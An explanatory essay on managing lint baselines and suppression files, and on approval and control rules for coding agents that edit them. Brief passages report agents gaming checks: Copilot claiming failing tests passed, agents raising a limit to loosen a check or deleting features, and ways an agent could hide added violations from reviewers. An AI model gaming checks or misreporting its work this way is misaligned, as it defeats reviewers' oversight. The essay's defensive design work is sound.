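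### Automatic pruning

In softius's thread, the developer of elm-review, a linter for the Elm language, argues that tools should prune automatically. Otherwise somebody who fixes a problem has to wait for the linter, learn that the fix made the run fail, and run it again, which can be slow on a large project. So elm-review lowers its counts itself and prints a friendly message with the number of suppressed errors left.

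The drawback is that the developer may forget to commit the smaller file, which leaves the old allowance on the main branch after the fix is merged. elm-review has a quick CI command that checks whether the run left uncommitted changes in the suppression files. With ArchUnit, a team can get a similar check by disabling updates in CI, which makes the run fail when the tool needs to delete an entry.

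Disabling updates also protects against deleting baseline entries by mistake. Nuyanzin, in *FLINK-33655*, reports a case from Apache Flink, a stream-processing system. The project used ArchUnit 1.0.0, which didn't support Java 21. When Nuyanzin ran the checks under Java 21, ArchUnit tried to delete stored violations, probably because it could no longer read the compiled code correctly. The run failed only because the command had disabled updates. With updates on, ArchUnit could have deleted violations that were still in the code, then reported them as new once the project upgraded ArchUnit.

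### An invented example: from 100 entries to 136

Suppose that a team starts with a baseline of 100 entries, one for each violation. At the end of every month somebody updates it, which adds four entries for new violations and prunes one for an old violation that a developer has repaired. After *t* months, the baseline holds

*B*(*t*) = 100 + (4 − 1) × *t*

entries, so after a year it holds 136. Every monthly check passes, because it runs after the update. An increase of three on a total of more than 100 is also easy for a reviewer to accept, although twelve of them add up to 36%.

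The net increase of 36 entries understates how many new violations the team accepted during the year, which was 48, because the team also removed 12 entries. The total doesn't show whether those 12 were original entries or recent additions. The baseline could therefore contain anywhere from 88 original violations and 48 added during the year to 100 original and 36 added.

The same code could have produced very different baselines under other policies. The table assumes that each month agents and developers introduce four new violations and fix one old one, and that nobody overrides a failed check.

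| Policy | What happens to the new violations | Entries after a year | Violations in the code after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed: nobody changes the file | Someone has to repair them | 100, of which up to 12 are unused | 88, or up to 100 if new ones take the unused places |
| Shrink-only: updates may only remove entries | Someone has to repair them | 88 | 88 |
| Overwrite: each update records whatever is there | The update accepts them | 136 | 136 |

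A policy that only lets the baseline shrink is stricter than one that keeps it fixed. The shrink-only policy requires up to 48 repairs before a merge, some of them in response to false alarms.

### Tightening ratchets in practice

esplint, a tool that tracks ESLint warnings, is a simple tightening ratchet. It stores the number of warnings in each file, fails if a number rises, and records the lower number if one falls. It can also add the record to the developer's commit automatically, so the lower limit isn't left behind. Its `--overwrite` option ignores the existing record and forces an increase, so the ratchet holds only as long as nobody uses that option.

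One of Apache Flink's projects sets out a shrink-only policy for ArchUnit in the comments of its configuration file. Developers can remove stored violations, but adding one causes a failure. Under the policy, developers should try to avoid violations that a rule correctly flags, and file an issue if the rule is wrong so that it can be improved. Filing an issue is a better response to a false alarm than adding a baseline entry because improving the rule also helps the next person who triggers it, but the developer may have to wait for the improvement.

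Shrink-only policies are hardest to follow when old code needs restructuring. In a discussion of ArchUnit, a user asks what to do after adding a parameter to a method that appears in the stored violations. According to the reply, the tool ignores only shifts in line numbers, so a new method signature makes the rule fail. Although the violation is old, the project has to remove its stored entry and add a new one. A team that forbids every addition would force the developer to fix the violation as part of an unrelated change. Allowing the replacement as long as the total doesn't rise would be more sensible, although it would also let a new violation take the place of a fixed one.

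Parallel work can also leave the baseline with the wrong count. Suppose two agents each repair a different `console.log` call in the example file `orders.js`, and each lowers the permitted count from 3 to 2. Git merges the two changes without a conflict because both made the same edit to the baseline. The file now has one violation but is allowed two. If each agent had instead added a call and raised the count to 4, the merged file would contain five violations. Both pull requests would have passed, but ESLint would then report all five violations on the main branch. A team can avoid both cases by updating each branch and rerunning the check just before it merges.

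### Room left by repaired violations

Constantinou's design text explains why ESLint fails on unused entries. If somebody fixes an error without updating the baseline, new errors can creep in unnoticed. Suppose developers have fixed 20 of the 100 recorded violations without pruning the file. The code now contains 80 violations, but the baseline still permits 100. Under count matching, 20 new ones can appear without being reported, as long as each breaks the same rule in the same file as one of the fixed ones. These may appear months after the fixes, so an agent may add violations that go unreported because of somebody else's clean-up, without either of them knowing.

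If the team prunes straight after the repairs, the limit falls to 80 and the check reports the next new violation. If 20 new violations arrive first, the counts match the first baseline exactly, so pruning removes nothing and a comparison of totals shows no change. Only a tool that matches individual violations could detect that a fifth are new. This is the best reason to make a run fail when it finds unused entries, even if it annoys the person who has just fixed something.

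The check can also miss a few unused entries. Stylelint, a linter for stylesheets, has suppression code based on ESLint's. The copy in Chromium's repository looks for unused entries only for files in the current run. If somebody deletes a file, its entry stays in the baseline and is never marked as unused. If an agent later creates a file with the same name, the old allowance would apply to it.

### Comparing each change with the latest main branch

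A team can avoid maintaining a file by using a moving baseline, where the tool compares each change with the latest version of the main branch. If *V*<sub>*t*</sub> is the set of violations after change *t*, the baseline for that change is simply

*B*<sub>*t*</sub> = *V*<sub>*t*−1</sub>

This works like the overwrite policy, except that the update happens automatically with every merge. A violation merged despite the check therefore counts as old from the next change onwards. In the invented example, if one in ten of the year's 48 new violations got through this way, the code would gain about five, with no record that anyone had accepted them.

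In the ESLint thread on Constantinou's proposal, EliSchleifer, who works on Trunk Check, objected that people have to manage baseline files and keep them up to date. Trunk's "hold-the-line" feature does the comparison dynamically, so when a team turns on a rule, existing violations automatically count as old.

Another participant called this impressive but disliked it, saying that it hides existing problems from developers, who then can't work on shrinking the baseline. A team would have to either rely on comparisons forever or turn the feature off one day and fix everything at once, which they said "will never happen".

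That overstates the problem a little, since a team can still run a full scan to see its old violations. But it has to remember to do so, whereas anyone can open a baseline file and see it get shorter with each repair. EliSchleifer's complaint about maintenance is also fair, because a team that finds the file tiresome may overwrite it. The moving baseline has another advantage with coding agents, because an agent can't add entries to a file that doesn't exist. However, any violation the agent gets merged still becomes part of the baseline.

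A compromise is to use both. The tool compares each pull request with the main branch, and once a month it also compares the main branch with a fixed commit, such as the one from the start of the year. A violation missed in March would still appear in the December report.

### New analyser versions and new rules

Sometimes a team has to update its baseline even though the code hasn't changed. A new version of the analyser may find violations that the old one missed, or word its messages differently, and a newly enabled rule may flag hundreds of places. TikTok describes updating the baseline for new rules as a normal use of its suppression tool. After a team enables the latest rules and ESLint reports thousands of legacy violations, the team runs `eslint-bulk suppress --all` and commits the result.

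An update like this mixes old violations with recent ones. Some of the thousands may be ten years old, while an agent may have written others last week, before the rule existed. If the team runs the command on a branch with other unfinished work, the update also accepts any violations that work has added. Refreezing in ArchUnit has the same effect. ArchUnit recommends it when the format of some violations has changed, but refreezing accepts all current violations, including those unrelated to the format change.

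Even rewording a rule can start a new record of violations, because ArchUnit identifies a rule by its description. According to the Apache Software Foundation's guide to Flink's architecture rules, somebody then has to delete the old record by hand, so the guide recommends that developers give each frozen rule a fixed description. If the project allows new records, an agent that rewords a rule and breaks it in the same change would have its violation accepted along with the old ones. maxxkia (2025) proposed that ArchUnit remove the leftover records automatically, but that wouldn't prevent the new violation from being accepted.

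Teams can limit the mixing by upgrading the analyser in a separate pull request that changes no code, and by recording only violations of the rule they have just turned on. PHPStan also lets a team keep several baseline files. According to a comment in the ESLint thread, some teams keep a separate one for each date they enabled new rules.

To find out how much of an increase comes from the tool, a team can run the new analyser on the old code. Let *V*(*a*, *c*) be the violations that analyser *a* finds in code *c*, with 0 for the versions at the first baseline and 1 for the current ones. The total increase splits into two parts:

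|*V*(*a*<sub>1</sub>, *c*<sub>1</sub>)| − |*V*(*a*<sub>0</sub>, *c*<sub>0</sub>)| = [|*V*(*a*<sub>1</sub>, *c*<sub>0</sub>)| − |*V*(*a*<sub>0</sub>, *c*<sub>0</sub>)|] + [|*V*(*a*<sub>1</sub>, *c*<sub>1</sub>)| − |*V*(*a*<sub>1</sub>, *c*<sub>0</sub>)|]

The first bracket is the effect of the analyser and the second is the effect of changes to the code. Suppose the team with 136 entries upgrades its analyser, which then finds 166 violations. The new version finds 125 in the code from a year ago. The upgrade therefore accounts for 25 of the 66 additional violations, and changes to the code account for 41. The 41 is slightly higher than the old version's 36 because the new version also detects other kinds of problems, some of which arose during the year.

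This may not work for very old code. As the Flink case shows, an analyser can depend on a particular version of the language, and a team may no longer be able to build code it wrote five years ago.

### When a baseline should grow

According to PHPStan's documentation, "The life goal of a baseline file is to not exist." Developers can never eliminate the file if they add errors they can't resolve. For such errors, the documentation recommends an inline comment, which can include a reason. But moving exceptions out of the baseline makes its size less informative, because the baseline can shrink while inline suppressions increase.

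A baseline can still grow for legitimate reasons. A team may turn on a useful rule that old code breaks, take over a legacy module from another project, or accept a violation during an emergency because a proper fix would take too long. If the team never let the baseline grow, it might leave the useful rule off.

*Suppress Violations*, in Salesforce's documentation for its code analyser, shows a way to record such decisions. An entry can name a rule, a file or folder, the largest number of violations to suppress and the reason. The sample entry permits five `no-console` violations in an old file and gives the team's plan to refactor it as the reason. With a similar note in ESLint's count file, a later reader would know why somebody had raised a number from 3 to 5.

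Comparing the current baseline with the first one helps to separate legitimate growth from drift, the gradual acceptance of new violations to get changes through. Git normally keeps the first baseline, so a team can recover it even after many updates. It can then run the current analyser on the code from that time and see which of today's entries were already there:

| Why the baseline gained an entry | Present in the original code? | Drift? |
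|---|---|---|
| A new rule or analyser version found an old violation | Yes | No |
| Someone renamed a method that contained an old violation | Yes, if the tool can follow the rename | No |
| The analyser raised a false alarm about new code | No | No, if the alarm really is false |
| The team brought in a legacy module | No | No, but there is more to repair |
| Someone accepted a new violation so that the build would pass | No | Yes |

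The comparison resolves only the cases where the violation already existed. It doesn't distinguish a false alarm in new code from an accepted violation, so somebody has to read those entries. In the invented example, that leaves at most 48 entries to read instead of 136.

Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC-2*, propose a similar separation for supervising autonomous robots. They compare a robot's behaviour with the state in which it passed certification, not with its recent behaviour. A robot that drifts too far from that state loses some of its authority. If its surroundings have changed so much that the original reference no longer applies, it needs a new certification, which must include tests for the failures already confirmed. The framework is only a proposal, and an analyser upgrade is a much smaller change than moving a robot to an unfamiliar building, but the same distinction is useful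 for code. After an upgrade, a team can calculate a new reference from the *original* code, so that the violations it has accepted since that version still show up as additions.

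## Who approves an addition to the baseline?

By default, an addition to the baseline needs no separate approval. Anyone who can propose a code change, including a coding agent, can usually propose a change to the baseline file in the same pull request, and one review covers both. GitHub requires that review only if an administrator has turned on required reviews. Even then, any user with write access can approve a change to a file that has no named owner, according to GitHub's *About code owners*.

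### How a reviewer can miss a raised count

Suppose the agent that adds `refundOrder` to the invented shop's software keeps its `console.log` call and raises the permitted count. The reviewer sees this change in the baseline file:

```diff
 "src/orders.js": {
   "no-console": {
-    "count": 3
+    "count": 4
   }
 }
```

The reviewer has to find the new call in another file, and the check that would have pointed to it now passes. If the agent regenerated the whole baseline, the raised count may also be one of hundreds of changed lines, most of them harmless.

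By default, GitHub's diffs hide files marked as generated, so if a team marks its baseline this way, some reviewers won't see an addition unless they look for it. Reviewers need to read these additions, and a simple remedy is a CI script that compares the old and new baselines and posts each addition as a comment on the pull request, with the line of code it exempts.

### Named owners

A stronger arrangement is to give the baseline its own reviewers. On GitHub, a file called CODEOWNERS lists who is responsible for which paths:

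```
/eslint-suppressions.json   @shop/code-quality
/.github/CODEOWNERS         @shop/code-quality
```

GitHub requests a review from a file's owners whenever a pull request changes that file. If an administrator requires owner approval, nobody can merge the change until at least one owner approves it. GitHub reads the list of owners from the branch the pull request will merge into, so an agent can't avoid an owner's review by removing that owner in the same pull request. The second line in the example stops someone from first changing the list in a separate pull request with only an ordinary review.

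Small mistakes can remove this protection. The last matching line takes precedence, so a later entry for `*.json` would override the baseline's owners. GitHub also skips any line with invalid syntax, and assigns no owner if the named team lacks write access.

One approval may not be enough for an addition to a baseline of security warnings. GitHub's *Required reviewer rule is now generally available* (2026) describes a rule that requires a set number of approvals from particular teams for particular files, such as two from the security team for changes to authentication code.

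Both arrangements match on file path, so they require approval for removing an entry as well as for adding one. If agents open 40 pull requests a week that only remove entries after a repair and 10 that add entries, the owners have to review all 50 to find the 10 that accept a violation. If its analyser supports more than one baseline file, a team could avoid this by keeping later additions in a separate file and requiring the owners' approval only for that file.

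### Requests to dismiss a security alert

GitHub's *Delegated alert dismissal* describes a more formal process for security alerts, which takes place outside the code. People with write access must request a dismissal, which an organisation owner or security manager then approves or denies. The organisation can also give other people this power through a custom role.

According to GitHub's *Delegated alert dismissal for code scanning and secret scanning* (2025), each request must include a comment explaining the reason, and the decision goes into an audit log. If the reviewer denies the request, the alert stays open. In the sample data in GitHub's *REST API endpoints for code scanning alert dismissal requests*, the reviewer denies a request whose comment reads "Token is already revoked, I'll remove it later". With a raised count in ESLint's file, the reviewer would have no such explanation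 to reject.

The requests expire, seven days after creation in the sample, but the documentation shows no expiry date for an approved dismissal. If nobody reviews a request, it lapses and the alert stays open, but an approved dismissal that nobody revisits can hide an alert for years. Turning on the process doesn't reopen alerts that people dismissed earlier, so a team that wants every exception approved has to review the old ones too.

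The process assigns approval by role but doesn't require the approver to be someone other than the author of the change. A security manager who writes faulty code can therefore dismiss the resulting alert without asking anyone.

### Review status in SARIF

SARIF, the common format for analysers' results, can record whether somebody has reviewed a suppression. Golding, one of the format's editors, gives the possible values in *More internal MS feedback* as "accepted", "underReview" and "rejected". The same set of changes added a field for a justification.

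This lets tools keep reporting a violation while its suppression awaits a decision. In *Exclude suppressions reported by semgrep in the artifact*, Bhat describes a change that makes one of GitLab's tools leave suppressed findings out of its report unless the suppression is under review or rejected. An agent could then propose a suppression without silencing the check.

However, Golding made "accepted" the default in the draft, and Bhat's change also leaves out findings whose suppression has no status. An unreviewed suppression therefore has the same effect as an approved one. A team that wants to use the status as a control has to make its tools write "underReview" for every new suppression and restrict who can change the status.

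SARIF is a format, so it doesn't determine who may request a suppression or decide on one. The suppression record in OASIS's *Static Analysis Results Interchange Format (SARIF) Version 2.1.0 Plus Errata 01* (2023) has fields for its kind, status, location, identifier and justification, but none for the approver or an expiry date.

### Deviation records and permits

MISRA, which publishes rules for C and C++ code in cars and other safety-critical systems, treats exceptions more strictly. Under its compliance guidelines, a project can never break a mandatory rule, and can break a required one only with a *deviation record*. The developers who need the exception prepare the record, which identifies the rule and the code and explains why the violation is justified. Someone with the authority to approve it must then do so, and each organisation decides who that is. Deviation records don't seem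 to have a standard expiry date.

A *deviation permit* describes in advance a kind of violation that may be justified, such as one needed to control hardware directly. A project using the permit still needs a record for its own case, but it can cite the permit there instead of repeating the whole argument.

Permits could work well for coding agents. If an agent has to cite a permit that people wrote earlier, the reviewer only has to judge whether the case fits the permit, instead of whether the agent's own reason for an exception is good enough.

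| Arrangement | Who asks | Who decides | Reason | Does the exception expire? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary required review | Author of the pull request | Anyone with write access | Not required | No |
| Code owners | Author of the pull request | Any one of the named owners | Not required | No |
| GitHub alert dismissal | Anyone with write access | Organisation owner or security manager | Required | No, only the request does |
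| SARIF review status | Left to the tool or team | Left to the tool or team | Has a field for one | No field for a date |
| MISRA deviation record | The project's developers | Whoever the organisation authorises | Required | No standard date |

### Giving exceptions an expiry date

The missing expiry dates help explain why exceptions remain after the reasons for them are gone. The security detection rules that Dhananjeyan and Kumaran studied have the same gap. A maintainer may write down why an exclusion exists, but the rule includes no condition for reconsidering it.

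A team can add the missing information in a file of its own. An entry for the call in `refundOrder` might look like this:

```json
{
  "file": "src/orders.js",
  "function": "refundOrder",
  "rule": "no-console",
  "reason": "The new logger cannot record order IDs yet",
  "requestedBy": "coding-agent",
  "approvedBy": "maria",
  "expires": "2027-03-01"
}
```

If *B* is the set of all such entries, the ones that count on day *t* are

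*B*<sub>active</sub>(*t*) = { *b* ∈ *B* : someone has approved *b*, and *t* is before *b*'s expiry date }

The tool compares the current violations with *B*<sub>active</sub> instead of *B*. When an entry expires, the tool reports its violation again as if it were new.

If an expired entry fails the check on every pull request, it would block whoever opens one on 1 March, even if they had never seen `orders.js`. They would have a strong incentive to postpone the date by a year. It would be better to notify Maria a few weeks earlier, and to let an expired entry block only pull requests that change the same file. If the team gave all 400 entries in its first baseline the same date, they would also expire together, and somebody would probably renew them all with one command. Expiry dates are more useful for later additions, which arrive a few at a time and have a reason that someone can check.

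If the reason for an entry depends on an event, a date is only a guess about when that event will happen. In this example, the team could instead link the entry to the task of adding order IDs to the logger, and review the entry when somebody closes that task.

### Who merges agents' work now?

Approval rules achieve little if people merge changes regardless of the checks. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (Cynthia, Das and Roy, 2026) examines how often this happens with pull requests from Claude Code, Cursor, GitHub Copilot and OpenAI Codex. Its initial sample, which runs to 1 August 2025, contains 9,427 closed pull requests from public GitHub repositories with at least 100 stars. Developers had accepted 6,819 of them.

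The researchers scored each developer's experience by the share of a project's closed pull requests that the developer had written or reviewed. They classed the top fifth of developers as core and the rest as peripheral. For the accepted pull requests, they collected the results of all automated checks from GitHub and counted the outcome as a success only if every check had passed. To link each outcome to one person's decision, they kept only the 6,337 pull requests where the same developer had given the agent the task and merged the result.

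| | Peripheral developers | Core developers |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted pull requests | 5,759 | 1,060 |
| Same person assigned and merged | 5,319 (92%) | 1,018 (96%) |
| All checks succeeded | 43.1% | 51.2% |
| Checks failed | 20.0% | 16.5% |
| No checks ran | 19.1% | 11.2% |

The last three rows add up to only 82% and 79%, and the paper doesn't explain the rest.

In one case, a peripheral developer asked Copilot to move interface tests to a new framework. Copilot reported that all the tests were passing when they were still failing. Several more attempts fixed most of the problems, and the developer merged the change with two checks still failing. In another case, Copilot's change failed a formatting check, and a core developer corrected the formatting and cleaned up the tests before merging.

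The difference in failures between the groups is small, and some of it has explanations other than carelessness. Peripheral developers merged 22% of their accepted pull requests into branches other than the main one, compared with 14% for core developers, and a failed check matters less there. Some projects may have had no checks to run. Cynthia and colleagues acknowledge that a check can also fail for reasons unrelated to the change. They didn't compare these results with pull requests that people wrote themselves, so the study doesn't show that developers are more careless with agents' work.

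The study is about discipline at merging and doesn't measure how people approve baselines. If an agent had added its violations to a baseline, the linter would have passed, and the pull request could have counted as a success.

The filter in the second row may be more relevant here than the results. In 93% of the accepted pull requests, the person who wanted the change also merged it. Somebody else may have approved it first, but only 1,501 of the 6,819 (22%) had any review comments. If a rule had required a human to approve additions, the approver in many of these projects would probably have been the person waiting for the feature.

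According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, if a repository requires approvals and you ask Copilot to make a pull request, your own approval doesn't count and another reviewer has to approve it. A team that uses Copilot should therefore name at least two owners for its baseline, because a sole owner may be unable to get their own requests approved.

### Four rules for agents

A team has to decide what an agent may do to the baseline. The practitioner's account of agents raising a complexity limit suggests that some agents will loosen a check if nothing stops them.

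The simplest rule is that agents can't change the baseline. A written instruction doesn't enforce this, and few projects seem to have even that. Madatha (2026), in *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, examined 6,145 agent configuration files and found that fewer than 1% declared any limits on permissions, compared with 33% of the files that define GitHub's automated workflows. Madatha admits that the 1% figure is shaky because it rests on a fragile detection program and only 31 confirmed cases. A ruleset, which is a set of restrictions that GitHub applies to a repository, is more reliable than a written instruction. According to GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets*, only people with admin access or a special role can edit one.

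If an agent repairs the old call in `shipOrder`, ESLint fails until somebody prunes the entry, which this rule stops the agent from doing. The check would have passed if the agent had left the call alone. The rule also doesn't guarantee real repairs, because the agents in *Fixed or Deleted?* couldn't edit the projects' rule files and still deleted features.

**Deletion only.** An agent can remove entries but not add any. For a count file, a script can enforce this by checking that

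*b*′(*f*, *r*) ≤ *b*(*f*, *r*) for every file *f* and rule *r*

where *b* is the permitted count on the main branch and *b*′ is the count in the pull request. Comparing totals wouldn't be enough, because an agent could remove an entry for one file and add one for another. The script needs no human reviewer, so it causes no delay and can't get tired. It will reject a renamed file unless it can recognise renames.

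False alarms are the larger problem with this rule. If the linter wrongly flags correct code, the agent's only allowed way to pass is to rewrite the code, which may make it worse. The agent might add a suppression comment instead, so the script should count new suppression comments as additions to the baseline.

**Additions with human approval.** The agent can propose an entry with a reason, and someone other than the person who assigned the task decides whether to approve it. This deals with false alarms and emergencies but adds delay. GitHub's *Enabling delegated alert dismissal for code scanning* warns that its approval process can cause friction, and advises organisations to have enough security managers to review requests regularly.

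Teams may drop a human approval step if it slows them down too much. By default, a project's automated workflows don't run on changes made by GitHub's Copilot coding agent until a person approves the run, because a workflow may have access to passwords and other secrets. In March 2026, GitHub made this approval optional because it delayed feedback on whether the tests passed (GitHub, *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*, 2026).

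Reviewer fatigue is harder to detect than delay. A reviewer who has approved 50 reasonable requests in a row may not read the next one closely, and the approval record won't show whether they did. The best protection is probably to send reviewers fewer requests, which is another reason to let a script handle deletions.

**A second AI system can approve an addition** on GitHub, where this has been available as a preview since September 2026. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) explains that Copilot's approval can count towards the required number if an administrator turns this on. The approval lapses when somebody pushes new commits. Administrators can also choose which files Copilot may approve, so a team can exclude the baseline.

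An AI reviewer costs little and doesn't get bored. GitHub estimates that a Copilot review uses between 5 cents and $5 of AI credits, depending on its size and depth. But Copilot reads its review instructions from the branch with the proposed changes, so the agent under review may have edited them. According to GitHub, Copilot also skips some types of file, including those in locations typically reserved for generated code, so it could miss a baseline kept there.

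Madatha rejects this kind of control on principle, arguing that one unpredictable component can't be a trustworthy check on another. That seems too strong, since human reviewers are unpredictable too and still catch mistakes. What matters more is whether the two systems make the *same* mistakes. If *q* is the chance that the first agent wrongly considers an exception justified, the chance that a bad exception gets past both is

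*q* × P(the second accepts it | the first accepted it)

Suppose each system would accept one bad exception in five. If their errors are independent, only one bad exception in 25 gets past both. But if they run on the same model and always accept the same arguments, one in five still gets through, and the second review adds nothing. No published study seems to have measured this for baseline additions. GitHub advises teams to supplement Copilot's feedback with a human review.

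| Rule for the agent | After it repairs an old violation | When the linter is wrong | Delay | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No write access | A person has to prune | A person has to add the entry | For every change to the file | Discourages repairs |
| Deletion only | It prunes the entry itself | It has to rewrite the code | None | No way to handle false alarms |
| Additions with human approval | It prunes, if a script can approve deletions | It asks for an exception | For additions only | Tired or hurried reviewers |
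| Approval by a second AI | It prunes the entry itself | It asks for an exception | Very little | Both systems may make the same mistake |

Most teams would probably do best to let a script approve deletions and have a person approve additions. A second AI system can check the agent's reason before the request reaches that person, for example by testing whether the new logger really can't record order IDs. How much delay is worth accepting depends on the rule. An extra `console.log` in a test file can do little harm, so a team could approve that whole category in advance, much like a MISRA permit. A new exception to a security rule in code that handles payments should wait for a person, even if the release is late.
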